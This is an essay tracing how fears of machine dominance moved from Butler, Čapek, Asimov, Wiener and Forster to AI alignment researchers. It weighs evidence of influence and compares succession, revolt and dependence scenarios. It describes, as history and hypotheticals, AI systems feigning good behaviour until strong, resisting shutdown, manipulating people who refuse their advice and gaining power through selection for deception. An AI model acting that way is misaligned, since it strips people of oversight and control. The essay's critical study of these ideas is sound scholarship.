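# How the fear of machine dominance passed from writers and critics to technical researchers

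## Who worried about machines, and how to tell whether an idea was passed on

Machine dominance is a state in which machines, or arrangements built around them, decide what happens and people no longer can. Writers have warned of different forms of it since at least the 1860s. Some expected machines to become humanity's evolutionary successors, and others expected artificial servants to revolt. Some feared that people would depend on machines so much that they could do little without them, or that technical systems would grow into a social order that nobody controls. Later writers warned of machines that would follow orders literally, with terrible results, and of machines that would improve themselves until they surpassed their makers.

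Between about 2000 and 2016, a small group of researchers turned part of this worry into a technical research agenda, a list of problems that people can work on with mathematics, code or experiments. Most of that work is now called AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what the people it serves intend or value. The older worry can look familiar in hindsight, but that doesn't show how much of it reached those researchers.

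### The circles, 1863 to 2016

Novelists, essayists and cultural critics worried about machine dominance before technical researchers did. Histories of AI risk often begin with "Darwin among the Machines", a letter that Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863.

Another circle formed around science fiction magazines after Hugo Gernsback launched *Amazing Stories* in 1926. Jack Williamson, a farm boy from New Mexico with six years of schooling, published his first story there in 1928. People in this circle knew one another through letters. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson recalled that the established writer A. Merritt had asked for a carbon copy of a serial rather than wait for the next issue, and that the two then planned a novel together. The circle also took the fiction seriously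 as forecasting. Williamson's first published piece, an editorial, argued that science fiction tested new ideas before scientists did.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, and the University of Illinois Archives credit him and John von Neumann with starting the Macy Conferences on feedback in biological and social systems. Philosophers of technology were making their own argument by the 1950s. In *La Technique* (1954), the French social theorist Jacques Ellul described technical method as a force governed by its own requirements.

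The Extropians, optimists who wanted to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, opened an internet mailing list in 1991. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posted there as a teenager, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. A research field followed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists two of its landmarks under 2016: the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

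The writers, critics and researchers who worried about machines overlapped in time. Ellul, Wiener and the editors of the science fiction magazines were all working in 1954, and the order in which their work appeared is not evidence of who read whom.

### The four parts of a framing

People who fear machine dominance can still disagree about what the danger is, what causes it, who is responsible and what would count as a remedy. A framing is an account of these four things. Considering each one separately makes it much easier to see what a later writer kept from an earlier text.

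I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, covered all four in a few sentences from 1959, reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The danger he described is "the extermination of the human race", with utopia as the other possible outcome. The cause is a machine good enough to design a better one, which sets off an "explosion" and leads people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Responsibility is less clear. Good wrote that the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, but someone has to give the machines their aims, presumably whoever builds them. His remedy is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

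Butler's letter describes a danger similar to Good's, machines holding supremacy over people, but proposes a completely different remedy, the destruction of every machine. Butler also blamed a whole society's daily work of improving machinery of all kinds, while Good was concerned with one kind of machine. Given these differences in cause and remedy, the similar danger is not enough on its own to place the two men in one tradition.

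### Citation, contact and resemblance

Explicit citation is the best evidence that an idea was passed on. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as Butler's novel *Erewhon* describes. Turing had also listed the novel's chapters on machines in the bibliography of a 1950 paper, and his mother remembered the book as an early favourite. Turing clearly knew Butler's work, but it is harder to tell what he took from it, because the talk was at least partly ironic and scholars disagree about the point of the irony. He certainly did not adopt the novel's remedy of giving up machines, since he wanted people to build thinking ones.

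Shared membership or correspondence is weaker evidence, because it shows that people had a way to exchange ideas but not which ideas they exchanged. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction* and for years the most influential figure in American science fiction, had studied under Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later wrote to him. Campbell was writing to promote dianetics, the mental therapy of the science fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard, and told Wiener that it suggested a new direction for cybernetics (Nevala-Lee 2018). Nothing that Nevala-Lee quotes from the letter concerns a danger from machines.

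One of Wiener's ideas probably did reach the magazines, though it was about scientific research rather than the danger of machines. Wiener remarked in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), while discussing atomic weapons, that a scientist's whole attitude changes once he knows a problem has an answer. In March 1952 Campbell offered the writer Robert Heinlein a plot in which officials use faked evidence to convince leading physicists that someone has already built an antigravity device, so that they will try to build one. Heinlein declined, and Raymond F. Jones wrote the story as "Noise Level" for the December issue. Nevala-Lee (2018), in *The Rest is Noise*, infers a link between the plot and Wiener's remark from Campbell's known interest in Wiener and the similarity of the two ideas. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't support the further claim that Wiener's warnings about machines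 reached the magazines the same way.

Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence that an idea was passed on, yet much intellectual history rests on it. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) follows a program that spreads through computer networks, learns to improve itself, seeks resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Muehlhauser uses Bostrom's term in the heading for Ryan's novel but gives no evidence that Bostrom had read it. Two people could easily have arrived at this plot separately, because anyone who imagines a capable schemer surrounded by stronger opponents will soon think of having it hide.

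### Muehlhauser's timeline as a historical source

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, posted the timeline on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2012. It has thirteen dated entries, from Butler in 1863 to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993, and it remains a convenient guide to scattered old texts. Its usefulness as history depends on how Muehlhauser chose the entries. He was looking for new ideas and arguments about AI as a potential catastrophe, so a text could qualify by being early even if nobody had read it. When a reader proposed the film *The Terminator*, saying it was what most people think of when they think of AI risk, Muehlhauser asked which new ideas it had contributed and left it out, although millions of people had watched it.

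To look for early examples, Muehlhauser also needed to decide what counted as an idea about AI risk, and he used the list his own circle held in 2012. This affected how he classified Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots under orders to serve people and guard them from harm end up supervising every part of life. Muehlhauser files it under "perverse instantiation", a term from Bostrom's then unpublished book *Superintelligence*, and under the fragility and complexity of human values, citing Yudkowsky and a 2012 paper he co-wrote. These labels fit the plot reasonably well, but Williamson described the story's origin differently. In a 1991 interview quoted by Galaxy Press, he said it came out of the atomic bomb's shadow and a general feeling that inventions made "with the best intentions" might end in disaster. Muehlhauser's classification turns Williamson's worry about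 technology outrunning foresight into the problem of a badly specified goal, which a researcher can work on.

Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had read the story. In an epilogue to Vinge's *True Names* (Minsky 1984), he named Williamson's robots while warning that people misjudge their own wishes. Muehlhauser's entry refers the reader to Minsky as a parallel but does not mention that Minsky had cited the story. Muehlhauser also quotes Turing's 1951 sentence about machines taking control but stops just before the words that name *Erewhon*. Those words are unnecessary in a list of first appearances, but they are firm evidence that one author on the list had read another.

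Ellul, Lewis Mumford, the American historian who wrote about machines and human character, and Langdon Winner, the political theorist of autonomous technology, have no entries. Their framings didn't match any of the arguments Muehlhauser was tracing back, so the search was unlikely to find them. The lack of an entry for Wiener is more surprising, because his 1960 paper on machines that carry out a purpose too literally would have qualified under almost any rule. He appears only in the comments, where Muehlhauser quotes a 1974 article on the "slave paradox", the wish for a machine that is both independent and subservient.

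In the comments, Wei Dai, a regular contributor, doubted that the list had been worth the time, since knowing who first had an idea hardly helps anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had been involved, and could help predict how often people reach such conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he found none.

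That last result is weaker than it sounds, since a search guided by familiar ideas will mostly return familiar ideas. The point about independent discovery is also in tension with the post itself, where Muehlhauser wrote that these ideas had grown and changed as they "passed from mind to mind" over many decades. Transmission and independent discovery could each explain the resemblances, so a list of resemblances cannot show which explanation is right.

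In the thread under *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a commenter called Dmytry objected that Muehlhauser was assembling "a cherry picked set" by leaving out the many qualified people who doubted the idea. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised it before 1993. Dmytry answered that nobody criticises a hypothesis before it becomes popular; people just voice different opinions. According to a further reply, Muehlhauser could act on the complaint only if such criticism existed in print. Both sides were right. The humanist critics Ellul and Mumford had different opinions about what machines were doing to people, but they did not set out to refute Good's explosion of machine intelligence, so a search for refutations would miss them, and so would a search for precursors.

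Later summaries have tended to present similarity as influence. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article by pedrochaves that draws on Muehlhauser's series, states that science fiction writers "picked up" Butler's idea, and names Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* and two of Campbell's stories from the 1930s. It cites no letter, review or memoir to show that either man had Butler in mind. Butler's letter circulated again on social media in January 2025, and the resulting news story was headlined *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*.

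### The three-era account

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) gives a fuller history in three eras. The first, which lasted until about 2000, consisted of speculation by Turing, Good, Vinge and a few others. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom restated the worry using decision theory, treating an AI system as an agent that acts to maximise expected value. This second era culminated in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. In the third, the machine learning era, the success of large neural networks after 2012 brought in money and people. Researchers added experiments to theory and began to question earlier assumptions, such as the expectation that progress would come in one sudden jump.

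From Good onwards, the claim that these ideas were passed on is well supported. Vinge drew openly on Good, and Bostrom developed Steve Omohundro's argument that systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Both influences are documented, and people stated the arguments more exactly over time.

The beginning of this history is less certain. Burden and colleagues call the alignment problem a "refinement" of the concerns in *Frankenstein*, in Butler and in Asimov's robot stories. Refining a concern means keeping it and making it more exact, but the formal work of the 2000s mostly set Butler's remedy aside. The fear that people will lose their abilities by relying on machines is a claim about people, so stating it more carefully would not turn it into a question about expected value, and testing it would take other methods. Burden and colleagues think early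 scepticism was reasonable because the ideas then lacked a formal framework or observations to support them. By that standard, a worry that nobody has formalised looks immature, though it may only be a different worry.

Describing the history as a field maturing also makes returning ideas look new. Burden and colleagues list among the developments of the third era the possibility that AI will weaken humanity's ability to deliberate. They also list scenarios in which many systems take over important work under competitive pressure, until people have lost most of their control without any single moment of takeover. They remark that this would not be very different from the present, with machines in place of today's powerful corporations and states. A writer named Cade had already made the competitive part of the argument in 1966. Cade argued that a nation that restricts what its machine may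 know will decide badly, while a nation that does not will have surrendered its government to the machine. In the end, Cade concluded, the major nations must choose between surrendering control and being dominated by nations that have already surrendered it. Muehlhauser quotes the passage at length, under a heading about a military arms race for superintelligence.

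## Machines as successors and machines as rebels

In Cade's argument, nations lose control of their affairs although no machine ever turns against them. Most people instead picture a takeover as a revolt, in which machines resent their servitude and overthrow their owners. The alternative is succession, in which machines outcompete people and take their place, whether or not they are hostile. Succession requires only that machines keep improving and that people keep choosing the better machine. Making machines obedient would prevent a revolt but might speed up succession, because people hand over work more readily to a machine they trust.

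### Butler's case for succession

Samuel Butler argued that machines would succeed humans in his 1863 letter and at greater length in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a remote country whose people had destroyed most of their machinery some five hundred years earlier. The narrator spends three chapters translating "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to do so. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, the American botanist Asa Gray may have published the first comparison of machines with species in 1860, when he described outdated boats as extinct species. Gray was using the comparison to explain natural selection, while Butler used it to ask where the selection of machines would lead.

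Butler's argument in *Darwin Among the Machines* begins with descent. He traced machinery from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of its day, and wished that someone would sort machines into genera and species. He also found a vestigial organ in the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table and had shrunk with disuse. People select machines for their usefulness, so useful designs spread and useless ones die out, as clocks might if everyone came to carry a watch.

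In *Erewhon*, Butler put more emphasis on the speed of change. The treatise's fictional author fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine. He says that conscious beings may have existed for twenty million years, while machines have advanced enormously in the last thousand, and he expects no matching advance in human bodies or minds.

An obvious objection is that machines do not breed. The author answers that red clover cannot breed without the humble bee either, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. Machines already make most other machines, and people help them do it as the bee helps the clover. No steam engine has ever built another, but he says a complicated machine is more like a city than an animal, and each of its parts has its own specialised breeders.

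He also answers readers who think an engine cannot be a form of life because it has no mind. He argues that either many actions people call mechanical already involve a little consciousness, in which case engines may have some too, or conscious human beings descended from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could do the same. He also argues that a train driver, who seems free to stop an engine that cannot help running, is less free than he appears. The driver stops only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they supply him with food and warmth, and the engine likewise stops working without fuel.

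The argument ends with people's motives. Machines cannot struggle with one another for survival, so people do it for them. A man prospers by adopting the best machines and scrapping the rest; otherwise he falls behind his competitors and may even die. More and more people spend their lives mining coal for engines or stoking and repairing them. The machines turn from servants into masters "by imperceptible approaches", and their wishes never clash with people's badly enough to cause a fight. People end up as domestic animals, well fed and kindly treated because they are still needed to help machines reproduce and to repair them.

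The treatise raises the best objection to its own argument. A machine that stops serving people goes out of production, so selection ought to keep machines subordinate for ever. The treatise replies that machines "serve that they may rule". This apparent paradox makes sense if we distinguish individual people from people in general. Owners each choose the machine that serves them best, and together their choices produce a result that nobody chose. Any owner who dropped out alone would be at too great a disadvantage.

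Butler makes a good case that people could lose control, but a weaker case that machines would rule them. A society that depends on its machines and cannot steer their development is subject to a competitive process it doesn't control. To rule that society, machines would have to direct things themselves. Butler's nearest example was the governor, the device that regulates a steam engine's speed, and he relied on another hundred thousand years of progress to produce machines that could do the rest.

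### Machines as human limbs

Butler also wrote the main reply to his own argument. On 1 July 1865 a London paper published "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of his letter. On 29 July the Christchurch *Press* printed his reply, "Lucubratio Ebria", which also appears in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In it he wrote that "a previous correspondent of this paper", Butler himself, had been mistaken to treat machines as living creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind.

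On this view machines are extra limbs, and they do not compete with people any more than legs do. An ape that picked up a stick lengthened its arm, and people have gone on adding limbs ever since. A pocket-book serves as a memory, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

Butler saw that this changes the danger without removing it, because such limbs cost money. A rich man can attach a steamship to himself and travel to England whenever he likes, while a poor man can go only as far as his legs carry him. Butler wrote that the principal varieties of the human race are therefore the rich and the poor, and that one could rate a man by the horse-power he can afford to set in motion. He admitted that some of this was open to question. But if machines are limbs, the power most people seem to be losing to machines has gone to the people who own more of them.

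In *Erewhon* a second writer replies that machines are extra human limbs, and loses the debate. The comparison fits spades and trains, which do nothing useful until someone takes charge of them. It is weaker for machines that regulate themselves, because people direct their limbs, and an owner who cannot follow what a machine is doing does not really direct it.

### How seriously Butler meant it

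Several reviewers of *Erewhon* assumed that Butler was making fun of Charles Darwin, and he wrote to Darwin to deny it. In the letter, catalogued as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the idea that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it for fun, then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the natural world. He had not revealed this, partly because he thought the novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear. A month later, in his preface to the second edition, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and hinted at Joseph Butler's book without naming it. He then promised Darwin a copy and, according to the summary of *Letter no. 8361*, assured him that he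 had "intended no villainy by the machines".

These denials are good evidence that Butler was not mocking Darwin. They are weaker evidence of how much of the machine argument he believed, because he was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended. According to the web page *darwin among the machines*, Lewis Mumford thought readers should discount only the letter's closing call to destroy every machine.

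The novel mostly supports what Butler told Darwin. The treatise's author relies on evolution throughout, yet at the end he declares he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even his remotest ancestors were not human. He says he feels the same horror at the thought of machines surpassing his descendants, and he rests his case for destroying the machines on that feeling. Butler felt no such horror at evolution, so the passage reads like a parody of Darwin's opponents. In his 1901 preface, Butler also said that the essay on limbs had led him to a biological theory he still considered "quite sound", but he made no such claim for the treatise.

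The first extended argument for machine succession was probably a demonstration of how far a clever analogy can mislead. Its claim that competition can push every owner towards a result that none of them wants could still be right, because it does not depend on any likeness between engines and animals.

### Two readers of Butler

Turing predicted that machines would take control, as in *Erewhon*, in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider what would follow. He said intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He expected machines to take control partly because they would not die and could sharpen their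 wits by talking to one another.

In a BBC talk in May 1951, Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, people would feel humbled as a species, much as they would if pigs or rats overtook them. He said that if machines overtook people at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years.

The reference to *Erewhon* shows that Turing took the outcome of the story from Butler, but he did not take its mechanism. Butler's machines improve because people select and build better ones, while Turing's improve by conversing with each other, which leaves people with much less to do. Turing did not describe the machines as resenting anyone, so he, like Butler, predicted succession.

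Norbert Wiener had cited Butler earlier, in *Cybernetics* (1948), where he wrote that automatic factories had turned the dominance of machines over people from a metaphor into an immediate problem. He described the problem as economic. Machines would do the work of slaves, and anyone competing with them would have to accept the conditions of slave labour. The first industrial revolution had devalued physical labour, and the next would devalue mental labour, at least for routine decisions. Eventually a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener took this warning to trade union leaders in the Congress of Industrial Organizations. The one or two he reached were sympathetic, but neither he nor they got any further with it.

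Wiener and Turing had met in England in the spring of 1947. Wiener recalled discussing cybernetics with Turing but did not mention Butler, so the meeting is not evidence that either man led the other to the novel.

In 1960 Wiener returned to Butler in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a paper for the journal *Science*. He complained that people dismissed Butler's predictions because they assumed that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it. He added that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, while newer ones could do some thinking and communicating. Butler had told Darwin nearly ninety years earlier that the theory was a joke, but Wiener treated it as a forecast and wrote of a "catastrophe foreseen by Butler".

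### *R.U.R.* and the workers' revolt

The best-known early story of artificial workers in revolt is *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. It was first performed in 1921, and English-speaking audiences know it from Čapek (1923). Čapek's brother Josef coined the word "robot" from *robota*, the Czech for drudgery or servitude. *Robot Makes Free* (Nemenyi, 2023) dates the word's arrival in English to the opening of the Broadway production on 9 October 1922.

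The robots of the play are artificial people. In *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, a newspaper column that appeared in English in 1996, Čapek complained that people had come to imagine robots with metal limbs and cogwheels inside. In the play, the engineer who designs the robots leaves out every human trait that is useless for work. Domin, the manager of the robot factory, promises that they will make goods so cheap that poverty will end and nobody will have to work. Human workers riot and smash robots, so people arm the robots against the workers, and governments then buy more as soldiers. Women stop having children. Eventually the robots rise and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

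The human race is already dying out when the revolt begins. Robots do all the work and people no longer have children. This is a form of succession, and the uprising completes a process that began with the demand for cheap labour. When the survivors look for someone to blame, the robot company's business manager points out that demand determined how many robots it made, because the whole world wanted them.

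Čapek objected to critics who thought the play was mainly about robots. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of it in London, he replied in the *Saturday Review* that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in an online introduction to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Jordan notes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* that the First World War had appalled Čapek. He summed up one theme of the play, which he called the comedy of science, by saying that a product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands".

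Čapek also had in mind what he called a comedy of truth. He wrote that Domin is right that machines can free people from hard labour, that Alquist is right that this kind of progress demoralises them, and that the robots are right to revolt. Audiences have mostly remembered the revolt, but Čapek's own account gives at least as much weight to the question of what becomes of people when nobody needs their labour.

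### Asimov's engineering answer

Isaac Asimov, a young chemist who wrote for John W. Campbell's *Astounding*, had grown tired of stories about robots that destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that the plot treated knowledge itself as a crime deserving punishment. He argued that engineers would build safeguards into robots, just as knives have hilts and electric wires have insulation.

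Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Under these laws, a dangerous robot is a faulty product rather than a rebellious creature, and its maker is responsible for preventing the fault by design. Later researchers recognised this outlook, although many of his plots depend on the laws going wrong.

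Asimov did not entirely give up the idea of the resentful slave. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, says that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior. She believes that robots, which are physically and to some extent mentally superior to people, share this resentment, and that only the First Law keeps them slavish.

The laws also fail to prevent succession. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines come to dominate humanity without rebelling. Great computers manage the world economy and arrange small setbacks for people who oppose them, because the computers have concluded that losing their guidance would harm humanity. They never break the First Law as they understand it, and Calvin is pleased to find that they now control the future of mankind.

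### Wiener's slave argument

Wiener thought that no safeguard could make machines both highly intelligent and fully obedient. In the 1960 paper, he observed that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave to be subservient and also intelligent enough to be useful, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He wrote that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener expected the same to happen as machines became more capable.

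The enslaved Greek philosopher can illustrate two problems. One is motive, because the philosopher has wishes of his own and is clever enough to get his way. The other is understanding, because even if the philosopher sincerely wants only to help, the Roman cannot tell his good advice from his bad. The Roman must either follow the advice on trust or do without it.

An enslaved person has a life and interests that no owner can remove, whereas a machine's builders decide what it is for. Wiener described checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play, but the programmers had no reason to worry that these programs wanted freedom. Intelligence does not by itself bring a dislike of taking orders. If Wiener meant that it does, he was wrong, and so was Asimov's Calvin.

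This reply assumes that the builders succeed in giving a machine the aims they intend. Anyone who makes it must also answer Omohundro's argument about self-protection. A machine that resists being switched off so that it can finish its task has no grievance, but its owner faces much the same difficulty as the owner of a rebel.

The reply does not resolve the problem of understanding at all. A machine with no interests of its own can still direct its owner's decisions if the owner cannot judge them. This is closer to what Wiener wrote about the Roman, whose slave dominates him without rebelling.

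Wiener had earlier presented the Greek slave as a threat to his master. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he used the slave to attack people who hoped that machines would spare them difficult thinking, as such a slave might have done for his master. He warned that a goal-seeking machine would not necessarily seek our goals unless its designers had foreseen every step, so automation would require more human thought.

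In the same book, Wiener argued that obedience itself could be dangerous. He described the "gadget worshiper", a kind of manager who likes meek subordinates and is delighted to discover machines that never answer back. He cited *R.U.R.* for this ideal worker. A human subordinate given a wicked order may hesitate or look disapproving, but a perfectly subservient machine will do neither. Complete obedience would therefore be undesirable even if engineers could achieve it, because it would remove a check on the person giving the orders.

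Developers are still trying to settle this trade-off. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as *THE Journal* reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control". Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A company needs such a ranking only if it expects control and capability to conflict sometimes, which is a milder form of Wiener's claim. The ranking addresses the machine's motives more than people's understanding of it, since the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it.

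### Succession as something to welcome

Butler had imagined people who would be content with machine rule. The treatise's author complains that many Erewhonians see nothing wrong with becoming domestic animals as long as they are comfortable, and think it foolish to envy their benefactors. He replies only that he has nothing in common with anyone who argues that way.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted succession with more pride because he saw the machines as humanity's offspring. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted a "postbiological" world in which they have displaced humanity. He estimated that a machine would need about ten trillion operations per second to match the human brain, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. He saw a possible precedent in the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began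 as replicating clay crystals, which built organic molecules that were useful to them and eventually replaced them. Moravec thought that culture and machines might replace DNA in the same way.

Moravec thought some people might be able to join their successors. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer, replaces each layer with a simulation and checks with the patient that nothing feels different, until the whole mind is running on a computer.

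Moravec's prediction is close to Butler's, although that alone does not show that he got it from Butler. Butler compared the people of the future to horses and dogs, while Moravec compared the machines to children, and most parents hope that their children will outlive them and do better. Minsky made the same comparison in a 1994 *Scientific American* article, in which he asked whether robots would inherit the earth and answered yes, as our children.

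The comparison between machines and children leaves out important differences. Children usually inherit from parents who die of other causes, whereas machines could take over while most people are still alive. Most people have also not agreed to have machines as their descendants. It is also unclear whether the machines would be conscious, and if they were not, Moravec's pride in his "mind children" would be misplaced. Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious and compared it to a Disneyland without children.

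Richard Sutton is among the most prominent recent defenders of succession. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In a 2023 talk, he argued that people should prepare for succession without fear. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable: no single authority or consensus runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power. He added that people can choose whether to regard the successors as part of humanity.

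Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, accepts much of this account of competition and fears the result. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) he argued that competitive pressure will lead companies and armies to favour AI systems that take over human roles, and that selection will tend to reward systems that are selfish, deceptive and good at gaining power. This is Butler's mechanism with rival firms as the breeders. Hendrycks did not regard the outcome as fixed, and he proposed designing the systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

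Sutton and Hendrycks therefore disagree less about how succession could happen than about whether anyone can or should prevent it. Even if all four of Sutton's claims are true, they support a forecast of succession without showing that it would be good. Selection favours whatever spreads, which need not be what people have reason to value. People have the most power to change the situation described in his first claim, because it is a lack of political agreement and not a law of nature.

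## Dependence on machines and the loss of human ability

Sutton and Hendrycks both expect machines to gain power by outperforming people. But people could also lose control by forgetting how to do without machines. They hand over a task, lose the skill to take it back, and keep only a formal power to refuse. This can happen even if the machine is merely adequate, and it doesn't require the machine to be hostile or mistaken. Butler had imagined servants turning into masters by imperceptible steps, and three later works of fiction describe those steps in detail.

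### Forster, Asimov and Vonnegut

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), nearly everyone lives alone in an underground room, and a worldwide system called the Machine provides air, food, medicine, music and conversation at the press of a button. People lose their physical abilities first. A passenger boarding an air-ship drops his copy of the Machine's instruction book. At home the floor would lift it back to him, but here it stays on the ground. He feels his arm muscles to find out how they have failed him, and the other passengers walk over the book.

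People next lose the knowledge of how the Machine works. Its designers have died and left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, a lecturer named Vashti complains to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint. Nothing happens, and she gets used to the noise, just as people get used to stinking bath water and mouldy artificial fruit. When the beds stop arriving, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Eventually the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works.

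By then people also have no way out. Years earlier the authorities had abolished respirators, which people needed to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objected because hardly anyone wanted to go. This may be the most useful detail in the story, because it shows people giving up an option when it seemed worthless, long before they needed it. Some of the helplessness in Forster's world results from policy rather than convenience, since the authorities also destroy infants who look likely to grow strong and expel dissenters to die in the outer air.

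Forster's Machine breaks down, but in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the machines that manage the world economy work perfectly. Unemployment and famine have disappeared. When Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors and asks for a check, the research director replies that no human being could carry one out. Engineers had used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one, and had repeated the step ten times.

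People in the story are still allowed to ignore the machines' advice, and Byerley suspects that a group of powerful industrialists is doing so on purpose. Susan Calvin tells him that it makes no difference. The machine treats every refusal as data and adjusts its next answer so that an executive who disobeys in the usual way produces the result it intended. Asimov adds the idea that people can keep the legal right to refuse a machine's advice and still have little control over it, because it can predict how they will use that right.

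Calvin admits that she is guessing. Byerley had asked one machine to explain an error, and it had answered only that the matter admitted of no explanation. He is horrified, but she replies that humanity never controlled its future anyway, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. She has a point, but people could at least study a depression or a drought and prepare for the next one. Calvin's machines make that kind of progress impossible by keeping people from learning the explanation.

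Another official in the story insists that the machines are only tools. To show that people are still necessary, he mentions cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, but cannot say how they do it. The example also suggests why some skills would be hard to recover. If the buyers retired without training anyone, no written directions could replace them.

Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is about people who are comfortable and useless. Engineers have recorded a master machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes. Tests divide the population into a small class of managers and engineers and a large class who can join the army or a public works corps. Vonnegut took the idea of machines devaluing human labour from Wiener, and his hero, Paul Proteus, credits Wiener with it. The robots in Williamson's story force their help on people, but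 Vonnegut's machines do not. Rebels eventually smash the machines, and soon afterwards people are cheerfully repairing a drinks machine. Unlike Forster's characters, they can rebuild the system they depend on, but this skill does not protect them, because they start using it to restore the system that made them useless.

### Why electricity does not rule anyone

The argument behind these stories has three premises. Each decision to hand a task to a machine is sensible for the person who makes it. Skills that people stop using decay, or the next generation never learns them. In time, switching the machines off would do more harm than anyone is willing to accept. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a bomber, expressed this last premise in 1995 when he wrote that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. The conclusion is that people can no longer use their power to refuse.

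All three premises seem to be true of electricity. Households and factories had good reasons to connect to the grid, few city dwellers could now feed or warm themselves without it, and a long national blackout would kill many people. Yet electricity does not rule anyone, so the premises as they stand do not establish the conclusion.

The first premise applies to almost every useful invention, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous handover from a harmless one. It also needs a qualification, because a handover may make sense for an employer but not for the worker.

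The second premise is only partly true of electricity. Most people cannot wire a house, but electricians can, and they keep the skill because they use it every week. No single engineer understands every part of a national grid, just as nobody understands the whole of Forster's Machine, but engineers working together can find a fault and fix it. Forster's characters have lost this shared ability, and that loss matters much more than whether any one person understands the whole system.

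As for the third premise, people almost never need to switch the grid off to control it. Regulators set prices, governments close coal plants, and operators decide which areas lose power first in an emergency. Even when a system would be very hard to do without, people may still control it as long as they can change how it runs.

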